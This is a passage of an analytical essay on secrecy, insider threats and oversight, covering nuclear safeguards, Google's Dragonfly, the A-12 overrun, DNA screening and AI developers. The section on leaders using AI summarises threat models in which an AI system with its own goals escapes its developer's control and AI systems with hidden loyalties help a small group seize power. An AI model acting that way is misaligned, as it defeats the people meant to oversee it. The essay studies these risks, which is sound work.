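Compartments must admit some people, so organisations also need ways to guard against those they admit. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by Matthew Bunn of Harvard and Scott Sagan of Stanford, draws lessons from past failures for people who guard nuclear sites. It warns managers not to assume that insider problems happen only elsewhere and not to depend on any single safeguard. Bunn and Sagan point out that every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known involved an insider, and they think the unexplained thefts probably did too.

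Bunn and Sagan warn against expecting background checks to solve the problem. Snowden, Manning and Teixeira all had clearances. A check examines a person's past, so it can miss debts, grievances and new loyalties that develop years later. Repeating the checks helps. Nicholson began selling secrets in June 1994, after what he described as a bitter and costly divorce. In October 1995 he failed a routine lie-detector test, which led the authorities to watch him and then arrest him in November 1996.

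However, spies are so rare that a test applied to everyone will mostly flag honest people. Suppose ten of an organisation's 10,000 employees are spies, and a test flags 80 per cent of them and 5 per cent of everyone else. It will flag eight spies and about 500 honest employees, so more than 98 per cent of those flagged will be innocent. The organisation may find the eight if it investigates everyone flagged discreetly, but suspending them all would remove about a twentieth of its staff and create many new grievances.

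A two-person rule requires a second authorised person to be present or give approval before anyone can do something especially sensitive. Unlike compartments, it limits what even the most senior expert can do alone. If two people each have a 0.5% chance of turning dishonest within five years, the risk that both do so independently is 0.0025%. But if whoever turns first has a 5% chance of winning over the other, the risk rises to about 0.05%, which is twenty times as high but still a tenth of the risk from one person working alone. Bunn and Sagan warn against assuming that insiders will never conspire. Rotating the pairs should make conspiracy harder.

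The rule works best for physical materials and for copying large files. It cannot stop someone from remembering what they legitimately read, as Hoffman did. It also makes access lists longer, because the second person must understand the work well enough to notice something wrong. A junior colleague may also be reluctant to refuse a manager like Williams, so the second person needs to report to someone else.

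Access logs can reveal misuse that nobody saw, but only if someone reads them. According to the 2024 indictment, Google discovered Ding's uploads of 2022 and 2023 when it searched its records in late December 2023, after learning that he had presented himself to investors as the head of a Chinese company. By then, the evidence had existed for more than a year. The CIA's programming network had too few records to search, even after the theft. Log reviewers also need to see across compartments, which makes theirs another powerful role for the organisation to watch.

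Colleagues often notice a problem before any software detects it. Tips made up more than a quarter of the detection methods Herbig could identify, although some came from foreign sources rather than colleagues. But each colleague may see only one sign. Teixeira's supervisors knew about different incidents, and the CIA found that poor communication among its medical, personnel and security offices had sometimes kept it from recognising a threat. This is a hidden profile like the one Stasser and Titus gave their students. An organisation can reduce the problem by giving one small team the right to receive reports of such signs from every office.

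People will use that team only if they expect it to respond fairly. Helping a colleague through a divorce or an illness is kinder than reporting them, and it may also be better for security. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* argues that organisations should use research on human behaviour as well as technical controls. The Ivins case shows how difficult this can be. In 2011, a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists concluded that his medical records contained enough to disqualify him from his clearance, and that the Army could have obtained this information but had not pursued it. Stricter screening might have removed him. But if employees believe that seeing a psychiatrist will end their careers, many will avoid treatment, and their records will not reveal the problem. A rule that lets people step back from dangerous work temporarily,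 and return when they are well, gives them more reason to ask for help.

Studies of the known cases cannot establish how well any of these safeguards works, because insiders who gave up when they needed a second signature or spoke to a sympathetic manager do not appear in court records. Organisations could learn more by sharing their near misses. Nuclear operators routinely share safety incident reports through international bodies, but Bunn and Sagan found nothing comparable for nuclear security. Secrecy is part of the reason, because a detailed account of how one insider nearly succeeded could help another.

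## Can compartments hide misuse by the organisation itself?

Spies, thieves and leakers act against their organisation's wishes. Leaders can also misuse their organisation's knowledge, and unlike most spies, they decide what goes into a compartment and who may enter it.

Suppose the director of the invented vaccine laboratory secretly turns the project into weapons research. A hundred people work on it, and anyone who understands its purpose has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. If all hundred understand, the chance that at least one of them reports it within a year is 87%. If only five do, it is 9.6%. This is the same formula used for leaks, which applies to any disclosure, whether it endangers or protects the public. The real chance is probably lower than 9.6%, since the director would choose five people who were unlikely to object.

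The other 95 may still notice something odd. The technician might wonder why the sponsor has lost interest in the batches that would make the best vaccine, and the safety officer might wonder why army officers keep visiting. Each observation has an innocent explanation, but together they would be harder to explain. Need-to-know rules discourage the technician and the safety officer from comparing what they have seen, just as they discouraged Soviet weapons scientists. Anyone who becomes suspicious has to find someone who is allowed to hear about it, and the obvious person is the director.

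Leaders can also leave reviewers off the access list. In May 2006 the US Justice Department's ethics office gave up investigating department lawyers who had approved a secret programme of surveillance without warrants. Benen (2006), in *No access means no investigation*, quotes a letter from the head of the office explaining that his investigators could not get the necessary clearances. The attorney general later told the Senate that President George W. Bush himself had refused them. The refusal stopped the investigation without anyone having to show that the lawyers had behaved properly. The office got its clearances in November 2007, eighteen months later.

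### Google's Dragonfly project

In 2016 a few Google executives began planning Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would censor subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. Most of what outsiders know about its secrecy comes from The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018), which draws on four people who worked on the project. Three were still at Google and spoke anonymously. The fourth, Yonatan Zunger, was a senior engineer who had left in 2017.

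Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 staff learned of the plan. Managers told some of them they could lose their jobs if they discussed it with anyone outside the project. Two of the sources said leaders often avoided writing things down and took no notes at high-level meetings. Zunger said the teams within Dragonfly could not easily talk to each other, even about technical questions, except through the staff of Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China. He called this highly unusual, because people working on even Google's most confidential projects could normally talk openly with each other.

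Google required its legal, privacy and security teams to review every new product, and in January 2017 it assigned Zunger to write Dragonfly's privacy review. Dragonfly would link people's searches to their phone numbers and rely on a Chinese partner's data centres, so the government could easily find out who had looked for banned information. When the reviewers said they planned to check whether the system was secure against state hackers and whether users would control their own data, Zunger says Beaumont replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

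The six to eight reviewers continued their review and wrote a report of more than a dozen pages. It concluded that the Chinese authorities would expect Google to be part of their surveillance system, and that it would have little or no legal means of refusing. Zunger planned to present the report to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and other leaders, but the meeting was postponed several times. It took place in late June, but nobody told Zunger or the security team, and he believed this was deliberate.

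A company has ordinary commercial reasons to hide an unfinished product, and Google was also negotiating with a government that disliked publicity. These reasons could explain the short access list and perhaps even the separation of the teams, but they cannot explain why the reviewers missed the June meeting. The reviewers already knew about Dragonfly, so keeping them out protected no secret and only kept their objections from the people who could act on them. One current employee said the leaders' biggest fear was that internal opposition would slow the project down.

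Managers also told the Dragonfly teams not to discuss the project directly with Pichai, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, or the head of the legal department. Beaumont had told staff that Brin wanted to return to China, but Brin said in August 2018 that he had known nothing about Dragonfly. Two of the sources suspected that Beaumont had misrepresented Brin's views to reassure staff. If they were right, staff were misled about who supported the work, and the ban on asking Brin prevented them from finding out.

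Most Google employees learned about Dragonfly in August 2018, when The Intercept revealed it after more than 18 months of secrecy. About 1,400 of them signed a letter saying they lacked the information they needed to make ethical decisions about their work. In October, Pichai called the project an experiment that Google might never launch, but staff said they had orders to have it ready between January and April 2019.

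Google declined to answer The Intercept's questions about the reviewers, and Beaumont did not respond. Caesar Sengupta, a Google executive, wrote on Twitter that there had been "no sidelining of privacy and security". Gallagher (2018), in *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project*, points out that Sengupta said he had worked on Dragonfly but did not mention that he was one of its leaders. Three colleagues support Zunger's account, but Google never gave its own detailed account.

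The reviewers had more influence once they found out what they had missed. Dragonfly's engineers had been using search data from 265.com, a Chinese website that Google owned, without telling the privacy team. After the team complained, Google shut down the system that analysed the data, which effectively ended work on the search engine, according to GigaLaw's *Google Shuts Down Project for Censored Search Engine in China* (2018). By then, human rights groups, American senators and Google's own staff were also attacking the project, so the same complaint might have achieved much less a year earlier. Google did not become more open about the project. The Intercept (2019) reported that managers held the performance reviews of Dragonfly's staff in secret, probably to keep other employees from scrutinising the project. In July 2019, a Google vice-president told a Senate committee that the company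 had terminated it.

Whether Dragonfly counts as misuse is debatable. Google had run a censored search engine in China from 2006 to 2010, and some employees thought the company should expand there even if that meant compromising on censorship. It is much clearer that the secrecy let a few executives get far along with a plan that many of their colleagues would have opposed.

### The A-12 aircraft

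Compartments can also keep information from leaders. The A-12 was a stealth bomber that the US Navy wanted for its aircraft carriers. It was a special access program from the start, and until the late 1980s the Pentagon gave Congress only selected information about it. The 1988 development contract had a ceiling of about $4.8 billion, and the contractors, General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, had to pay any costs above that.

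A Pentagon office routinely checked the costs of large contracts and often found problems before the armed forces reported them. Abba (2026), a former analyst there, recalls in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that classification prevented the office from checking the A-12 aircraft program. On 26 March 1990, during a review of four aircraft programs, a senior official got the office access. Another analyst, who entered the compartment that day, called the contract a disaster. The head of the office, Gary Christle, compared the contractors' monthly reports with those of earlier aircraft at the same stage. Within a day or two he estimated that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion.

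John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, heard this estimate on 4 April. He thought Christle knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12, and preferred the assurances of the Navy and the contractors. On 26 April the Defense Secretary, Dick Cheney, told Congress that the program was in good shape. On 31 May the Navy committed another $1.2 billion to buy six aircraft, and the next day the contractors admitted they could not finish development within the ceiling. Cheney cancelled the A-12 in January 1991. Secrecy had kept Christle from seeing the figures for two years, which left him new to the program and gave Betti a reason to discount his findings.

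But people inside the compartment had seen the problem earlier. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) describes how a Navy cost analyst calculated in July 1989 that the contract might exceed its ceiling by $200 million. The program manager gave his superiors a lower figure. That October the Pentagon's budget staff forecast an overrun of $500 million, but withdrew it after Betti and the Navy Secretary disagreed. A Navy inquiry concluded that the existing controls would have revealed the problems if people had operated them properly. The inspector general accepted this and found no evidence that anyone in the Defense Secretary's office had deliberately suppressed Christle's estimate.

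Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) lists excessive secrecy as one of four causes, alongside protective Navy officials, a timid bureaucracy and optimistic contractors. It reports that officials abandoned the standard reporting procedures and passed on information by word of mouth, as Google's executives later did. It also says an admiral refused to take the problem to the Navy's head of acquisition without a solution, in case he was given one he did not like. With access from 1988, Christle's office would probably have found the overrun a year earlier and had more authority when it did. Betti might still have ignored the office, as he had ignored the budget staff.

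The inspector general also found that secrecy rules could help a contractor control the officials inspecting it. In January 1990, a team of Pentagon cost analysts visited General Dynamics in Texas. Before they left, they had to hand over their notes so that the company could check them for secrets and send them on. The company lost one set, then concluded that it had contained nothing classified. The procedure seemed to follow the regulations, but the inspector general questioned any rule that gave a contractor control over inspectors' notes.

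### Leaders with AI instead of staff

Dragonfly needed a few hundred people and the A-12 needed the staff of two large companies, and any of them could have objected. Compartments can keep such staff uninformed, but a large project still needs some people who understand it. Two reports from 2025 warn that advanced AI could greatly reduce how many such people are needed.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published a report on internal deployment, meaning the use of AI systems within a company, often before anyone outside knows they exist. One of the main risks it describes is that a company might use a system with goals of its own to help develop the next systems, and lose control of them. Another is that a company could gain enormous power without anyone outside being able to notice or restrain it.

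*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group might use AI to take over a country. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse. AI systems that could do their work would make them unnecessary. The paper identifies three dangers: leaders could build AI systems loyal only to themselves, hide such loyalties in systems that other institutions then adopt, and keep the most powerful capabilities for their own use.

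If AI did most of the work in the hypothetical laboratory and only one colleague had to know its purpose, the chance of someone reporting it within a year would fall to 2%. An AI company might therefore be able to hide misuse without the elaborate arrangements that Google made.

Both reports describe possible futures, not past events. A company would still need people to run its data centres and guard its buildings, and some of them might notice what the computers were doing. An AI system may also leave a fuller record of its work than a human employee does, which would help an investigator, but only if the company's leaders cannot decide who reads it.

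### Would wider access be safer?

One remedy is to let more people use the most capable systems, so that no small group has them to itself, but each new user might also misuse them. Suppose a company's leaders have a 4% chance of seriously misusing a system within five years, and giving 100 more employees access would cut this to 1%. If each of the 100 has a 0.01% chance per year of seriously misusing it, together they add a risk of 4.9% over the five years, and the total rises from 4% to about 5.8%.

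Leaders could probably do more harm than a single employee, because they control all of the company's computers and staff. If their misuse were twice as harmful as an employee's, wider access would reduce the expected harm in this example after all. Nobody knows the real figures, and a small change in them can reverse the result.

It often helps to separate knowing about a system from being able to use it. Employees can object to a secret project if they know that it exists, who is using it and why. They do not need to run the model or see how it works. Zunger's objections at Google were about where the data centres would be and who could demand the records, and he could have explained them without revealing any of the search engine's code. Sharing such facts gives hardly anyone a new capability, though a rival could still learn from them where to look. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar similarly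 recommend tight security for the systems and more openness about what they can do and how companies use them.

### Inspectors who can enter every compartment

Sometimes an outsider needs to see the secret itself. Christle could not have found the A-12's overrun from a description of the aircraft's purpose. An organisation can give a few inspectors access to everything, but each inspector adds to the risk that everything leaks. In the laboratory with ten administrators, adding three inspectors who were as likely to leak as the administrators would raise that risk over five years from 4.9% to 6.3%. If a leak and misuse by the director would be equally harmful, the inspectors are worth having if they reduce the chance of misuse by more than 1.4 percentage points.

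Inspectors cannot always enter a compartment when they need to. *Special Access Programs* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that more organisations were monitoring the Pentagon's secret programs, but some had trouble getting access in time. Inspectors also have to know that a compartment exists before they can ask to enter it. An independent office could keep a register of every compartment, but the register would be a valuable target for spies.

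Leaders can take away access that they have granted. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, reported in 2026 that President Trump had removed more inspectors general than all other presidents combined, and that the Department of Homeland Security had revoked or denied its inspector general's access to several databases. A rule that gives inspectors access in advance is better than one that makes them ask each time, but somebody outside the organisation must be able to enforce it. Inspectors should also keep their own notes in a safe that the people they inspect cannot open.

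### Whistleblowers with secrets to report

A whistleblower channel gives fewer people access to secrets than a permanent inspectorate does, because its staff see only what someone brings them. Those staff still need clearances, because otherwise the whistleblower commits an offence by speaking to them. Staff of American intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to their inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress. In 2019 the acting head of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it credible. Congress received it only after the dispute had become public.

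Such channels can also resolve a suspicion without revealing the secret more widely. In the late 1990s someone complained to a Pentagon hotline about the use of special access rules on two Air Force programs. Department of Defense auditors with access investigated and reported no findings, so the complainant may have been wrong.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some whistleblowers at the companies that build the most advanced AI models. These whistleblowers may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whistleblowers who use it monthly updates. They must regularly send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal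 use of their models.

These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to find something alarming in another team's files would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. A company could narrow the protected group by giving fewer people that responsibility.

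SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in certain ways. These include expert help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks that an AI system carries out without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that executives ordered and supervised does not fit the description of cyberattacks well, and a project like Dragonfly would fall outside the definition. The law is therefore better suited to reporting recklessness than to reporting deliberate misuse by leaders. It also cannot help employees who do not realise that there is anything to report, and keeping employees unaware is the main thing compartments achieve.

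### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to doing this whether or not others did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to match the commitment. As of early October it is unclear whether either company has let an evaluator start work.

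An evaluator who stays for years could notice that a project had disappeared from view or that a team had stopped answering questions. But working permanently inside a company also creates friendships and dependence, and evaluators whom the company chooses, pays and can dismiss may be slow to challenge it. They also need someone outside the company to whom they can report without its approval. Otherwise, like Zunger, they could write a report that the leadership never has to hear.

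The security risk would depend partly on how many companies each evaluator works for. If one organisation sent the same people into both Anthropic and OpenAI, a single dishonest evaluator could expose the secrets of both. Separate teams would limit the damage, but they could not easily compare the two companies. Comparison can help evaluators spot problems. Christle, for example, recognised the A-12's trouble so quickly because he had seen the figures for other aircraft.

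## Can a small specialist team hold the dangerous detail for everyone else?

An organisation that needs dangerous knowledge can confine it to a small, vetted team of specialists. The team gives other staff something they can use without seeing the detail, such as a yes-or-no answer, a filter, a score or a redacted summary.

In the invented vaccine laboratory, five specialists could know the dangerous method and check every proposed experiment against it. Their colleagues would learn only whether an experiment may go ahead. If each person who knows the method has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any year, the chance of at least one leak over five years is 2.5% with five specialists, compared with 99.3% if all 1,000 staff know it.

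The colonel at Oak Ridge wanted something similar when he told Feynman to give the staff safety rules without the physics, but the staff had to recognise dangers that the rules did not mention. A specialist team works better for questions it can answer completely in one word, such as whether an order is on the list, than for questions like how to store a material safely.

### A filter for nuclear conversations

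Staff at an AI company cannot easily tell whether their model gives away nuclear secrets, because they don't know the secrets. Staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, do know them. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), they began testing Anthropic's model Claude in April 2024, and Anthropic believed this was the first use of such an advanced model in a top secret environment.

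After about a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Officials had written the list at a secrecy level that the company's staff were allowed to read, and the staff used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025 (Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025)).

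The NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). Anthropic generated the prompts from examples the NNSA had supplied, and officials checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. Anthropic then made improvements and repeated the process.

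Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Every error was therefore a missed harmful prompt. These misses made up 3.8% of all the prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so the harmful share must have been about

3.8 / 5.2 = 73%

If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have a 45% chance of getting through 80 of them without a false alarm. The test was therefore too small to rule out a 1% error rate, though nobody has shown that the rate is that high. Among real users, harmless conversations are far more common than harmful ones. If 100,000 people asked about nuclear subjects and 100 of them wanted help with a weapon, a classifier with a 1% error rate would catch about 95 of the 100 but also flag about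 1,000 innocent people.

Anthropic has since used the classifier on a share of Claude's real conversations. It wrongly flagged some that were only about events in the Middle East, but a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic gives no detection rate for real conversations, which would require finding the harmful ones that the classifier missed.

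The division of knowledge makes those misses harder to find. Anthropic's staff can examine real conversations but have only the list to check them against, and the NNSA officials who know the secrets checked artificial prompts. A dangerous conversation that showed none of the listed signs could look harmless to the staff, who would then have no reason to ask an official about it.

### Testers who report only the result

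AI companies also hire outside biologists and chemists to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. In system cards, the reports that accompany new models, the companies usually publish the conclusions and leave out the most dangerous questions and answers. This protects the detail, but makes it hard for readers to tell whether a low score means that the model is harmless or that the testers asked the wrong questions.

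Government institutes also test the safeguards meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute found weaknesses in the company's classifiers before and after release. Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the classifiers. A fault is easier to verify than a clean result because the company's engineers can try to reproduce the fault. When testers find nothing, a second team could repeat the test without seeing the first team's work, but more people would then handle the dangerous material.

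### Checking DNA orders without revealing the list

Laboratories routinely buy custom-made DNA, and a few orders could help someone recreate a dangerous virus. Many suppliers therefore compare orders with a list of known hazards. The customer's order may be a trade secret, and the list's details could help someone avoid detection. SecureDNA, a free screening system run by a Swiss foundation, is designed to keep both secret.

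*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes how DNA orders can be screened privately. The supplier's software cuts the ordered sequence into short pieces and converts each piece into a code. A database stores hazards as the same kind of code and checks for matches. Codes alone would give little protection, because a computer could encode every possible short piece and look up the results. The conversion therefore requires a secret key, which neither the supplier nor the database has. Separate key servers apply the key to disguised pieces that they cannot read, and limit how many conversions anyone can request. The supplier then finds out whether the order matches a hazard, and the process reveals almost nothing about a harmless order to the database.

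Anyone who obtained the whole key could work out both the orders and the list, so SecureDNA divides it among several servers using Shamir secret sharing. In the simplest version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each server holds one other point on the line. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the secret, but one point reveals nothing because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. Using a curve that takes three points to determine raises the threshold to three. Baum and colleagues give an example with five servers, any three of which can encode a piece together without assembling the key.

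Splitting the key into five shares is much more secure than dividing the vaccine laboratory's method into ten parts. An expert with seven or eight of those parts might guess the rest, but someone with two of the five shares learns nothing about the key.

The servers also replace their shares regularly, for example every two weeks. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into any given server in a two-week period. If the shares never changed, the attacker would have an 87% chance of collecting at least three within five years. If each replacement makes the old shares useless, the attacker has to break into three servers in the same two weeks, and the chance falls to about 0.13%. As with compartments, this assumes the servers fail independently. SecureDNA ran all the key servers for its early prototype itself, so one dishonest administrator might have been able to access several.

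Baum and colleagues tested the prototype on 67 million base pairs, the letters of DNA, from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. It refused about 0.4% of the genes. Every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it had matched, so there were no random false alarms. Some customers may have had good reasons for ordering the refused genes, and a laboratory's biosafety officer can approve an electronic exemption for such orders. The exemption applies a need-to-know rule to materials, and the officer who approves it understands the laboratory's work.

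Baum and colleagues say that SecureDNA is designed so that nobody knows its full list of threats. Scientists could add a newly discovered threat without showing it to the people who run the system or to other contributors. But every threat on the list at the time was already publicly known, so SecureDNA had not yet had to keep a new one secret.

*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025), an independent review, found that the system also depends on trusting a curator, who can see the hazard list in plain form, and a foundation, which controls the certificates on which the whole system relies. SecureDNA's developers told the reviewers that keeping the list secret was not very important, partly because most known hazards are already public. Secrecy does matter for the few new hazards that are not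 yet widely known.

Sherman and colleagues also found a weakness in how the system checked who was sending queries, which could have let an attacker exceed the limit on the number of queries. The developers fixed it in a later version. The limit matters because even yes-or-no answers reveal information. Twenty freely chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one item among a million. A SecureDNA query reveals far less because it covers only particular pieces of DNA, but someone who could send unlimited queries might still reconstruct parts of the list.

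The reviewers could find this weakness because SecureDNA publishes most of its code. The published code does not include the part that generates the list, and the developers said they also relied on monitoring software that the reviewers had not seen. Outsiders can therefore check the cryptography much more easily than the biological judgements behind the list. A customer will eventually complain if the curator wrongly lists a harmless gene, but nobody will complain if the curator leaves out a dangerous one.

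### Publishing a finding without all its data

A Microsoft-led group found a gap in DNA screening while preparing for a workshop in October 2023. Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the biochemist David Baker used AI to redesign a known toxin, then submitted the designs to four DNA suppliers. The suppliers' screening missed almost all of the designs, according to The Tech (2025). At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised the group not to distribute its paper.

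The researchers worked with others in the field to improve the screening software and put the new version into use. Wittmann and colleagues then published the finding in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), two years after the workshop. Until then, the people who could fix the problem knew about it, and most of those who might have exploited it presumably did not. The delay also left any supplier outside the group without warning.

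Other scientists need data and code to check a result, but the published paper could not include everything. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the group sorted its material into tiers by how dangerous it was. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, controls access. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. *Science* accepted the arrangement, and an endowment pays for it.

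This resembles a read-in for scientists outside the organisation that holds the secret. It leaves the study open to criticism, but only from people the committee admits. The usual problem with need-to-know also applies, because a critic may not be able to say what is wrong with the data before seeing it. American intelligence agencies have to justify refusing a tearline, and the requester can appeal. A similar rule would help here, especially if the committee includes friends or rivals of the people whose work an applicant wants to check.

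The idea may spread from data to software. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, another non-profit, reports that the group has recommended tiered access to AI models used in biology and plans a platform to show how this could work.

### Who decides what to restrict?

The NNSA's secrets and the DNA hazard list are both based on official rules about what is dangerous. Research organisations working on advanced AI often have no official list and have to decide for themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, and Conjecture, an AI company in London, have both published their policies.

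In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most of its research results internal "unless there is an explicit decision" to release them, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). MIRI was worried that open publication could speed up the development of a superintelligent machine that nobody could control. This default prevents a dangerous result from being released because someone forgot to review it, but it may also keep a harmless and useful result secret.

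MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* invited software engineers to join the new research. They had to decide whether to apply without seeing most of its results, so they had to rely heavily on trust in the people already there.

Four years later, Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) tried to turn general discussions about dangerous ideas into rules for an organisation. It left much of the judgement to project leads and a coordinator. A project lead understands the work best, but may overestimate its importance and therefore its danger. A coordinator can compare projects and apply a more consistent standard, but has to know about all of them, so this is another role that crosses compartments.

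Conjecture asked researchers elsewhere to comment on its policy before publishing it. This is a good way to get outside criticism, since reviewers can judge who decides and on what grounds without learning the secrets, though they cannot judge whether the organisation follows its own rules.

The drawbacks of either policy are much harder to assess. *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* described a move towards policy work and public outreach. The change reflected doubts about whether technical research could succeed in time, so it is not evidence that secrecy had failed. Secrecy may have slowed the research by keeping out useful criticism, but the problems might have been just as hard to solve in public. Gross could measure the effect of secret patents because the government released nearly all of them on the same day. To learn from its own restrictions, an organisation could set a review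 date for each secret and record whether outsiders used it after its release.

### Mistakes that outsiders cannot correct

Restrictions meant to prevent misuse can also obstruct defence against it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a supposedly new type of botulinum toxin. Two papers in 2013 reported that existing antitoxins did not work against it. The researchers withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because there was no treatment. But withholding the sequence also left fewer research groups able to develop a treatment.

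Other laboratories later received samples of the bacteria that made the toxin. They found that the toxin differed less from known types than the papers had claimed, and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. Until then, biosecurity officials had reason to fear a weapon with no known treatment. Lewis and colleagues conclude that excessive caution had made the danger harder to assess.

This is a strong argument against leaving a dangerous finding with the people who made it, but a weaker one for telling everyone, because a few other laboratories corrected the mistake once they had the samples. Suppose each qualified person who examines a result has an independent 10% chance of noticing an error. A team of three has a 27% chance, and a second team of three raises this to 47%. At the usual leak rate, doubling the number of specialists raises the five-year risk of a leak only from 1.5%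 to 3%. Thirty outside researchers would have a 96% chance of finding the error, but the risk of a leak would reach 16% if all 36 people knew the result. The second team adds much less if the first team trained it, since it may have learned the same mistakes.

Whether to tell more people also depends on who might misuse the information. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the likely adversaries are few and highly skilled, they may discover the information anyway, so sharing it mainly helps defenders. If there are many less capable adversaries, even something an expert could easily rediscover may be worth withholding. The most dangerous piece is usually the hardest to find, and it could be a practical skill rather than an experimental result. A specialist team that guards whatever looks most alarming may therefore leave that piece unprotected.

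It also matters when an organisation decides how to handle dangerous results. In September 2011 a virologist described at a conference how his laboratory had made a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. An American advisory board then recommended against publishing his paper and a similar one. The long public argument that followed drew attention to the research, and Lewis and colleagues warn that adversaries learn from such disputes which methods experts fear. They recommend deciding how to handle dangerous results before the work begins. The Microsoft-led group did not do this, but it got its advice before its paper was widely known.

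People who control access may also have selfish reasons for refusing it. A commentary on the toxin case, which Lewis and colleagues quote, calls it unethical to impede competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives. A specialist can delay a rival, or avoid an embarrassing correction, by saying the data are too dangerous to share. Someone who did not produce the result should therefore decide whether to refuse access.

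### Keeping the specialists and protecting them

A small team can lose its knowledge quickly. If each specialist has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, an organisation with only one has a 56% chance of losing that person within five years. With three, the chance that all of them leave in that time is 17%. Files would preserve some of what they knew, but not the tacit knowledge they used to judge borderline cases. A successor should start before the old specialist leaves, and can practise by judging old cases before seeing the previous decisions.

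The specialists, like the ten administrators in the leak model, are also an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service. The danger is greater if the same team handles several dangerous methods, because one member recruited by the service could reveal all of them. Separate teams for unrelated hazards would limit the loss, though each would need its own reviewers and successors.

Managers who cannot judge a specialist's work may also hesitate to question why he needs a sample or a file. Ivins, whom prosecutors suspected of sending the anthrax letters, was a trusted specialist of this kind. SecureDNA avoids relying on any one server by requiring several to act together, and a laboratory could similarly apply a two-person rule to its sensitive files. It could also mix in test cases whose correct answers an outside expert already knows, as Anthropic's testers unintentionally did for the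 nuclear classifier. If the team missed too many, its managers would learn that something was wrong without seeing the real secrets.

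## How do AI developers restrict what their own staff know?

AI developers can restrict the details of weapons tests to a specialist team, but not the know-how behind their models, because researchers create and use that know-how in their ordinary work.

### Why weights are easier to lock away

Staff can query a model without having a copy of its weights. RAND's framework for protecting weights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later extended to algorithmic insights, requires weights to stay on servers and off laptops from its second level upwards. In plans dating from October 2024, Anthropic similarly promised its researchers tools that would work without direct access to the weights (Anthropic, 2026).

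The file's size also protects it. If it holds a terabyte and the company's network lets out at most a megabyte a second, copying it out takes more than eleven days. A one-page description of a training technique would take a fraction of a second, and a researcher could remember it without copying anything.

To improve such a technique, researchers have to read code, change it, compare failed attempts and argue about the results; just putting questions to a server is not enough. They leave copies as they work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention notebooks on personal devices, chat logs, abandoned versions of code and drafts of conference talks. A company can delete many of these, but its researchers will still know what was in them.

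An insight is harder to protect if it is short, many people need it, it exists in several forms, or outsiders can infer it from the product. How much a thief gains depends partly on how long the insight stays useful before something better replaces it or someone else discovers it. Outsiders may see no trace of a subtle change to training for years. But the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, was easy to copy once outsiders could see one working.

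### RAND's five levels

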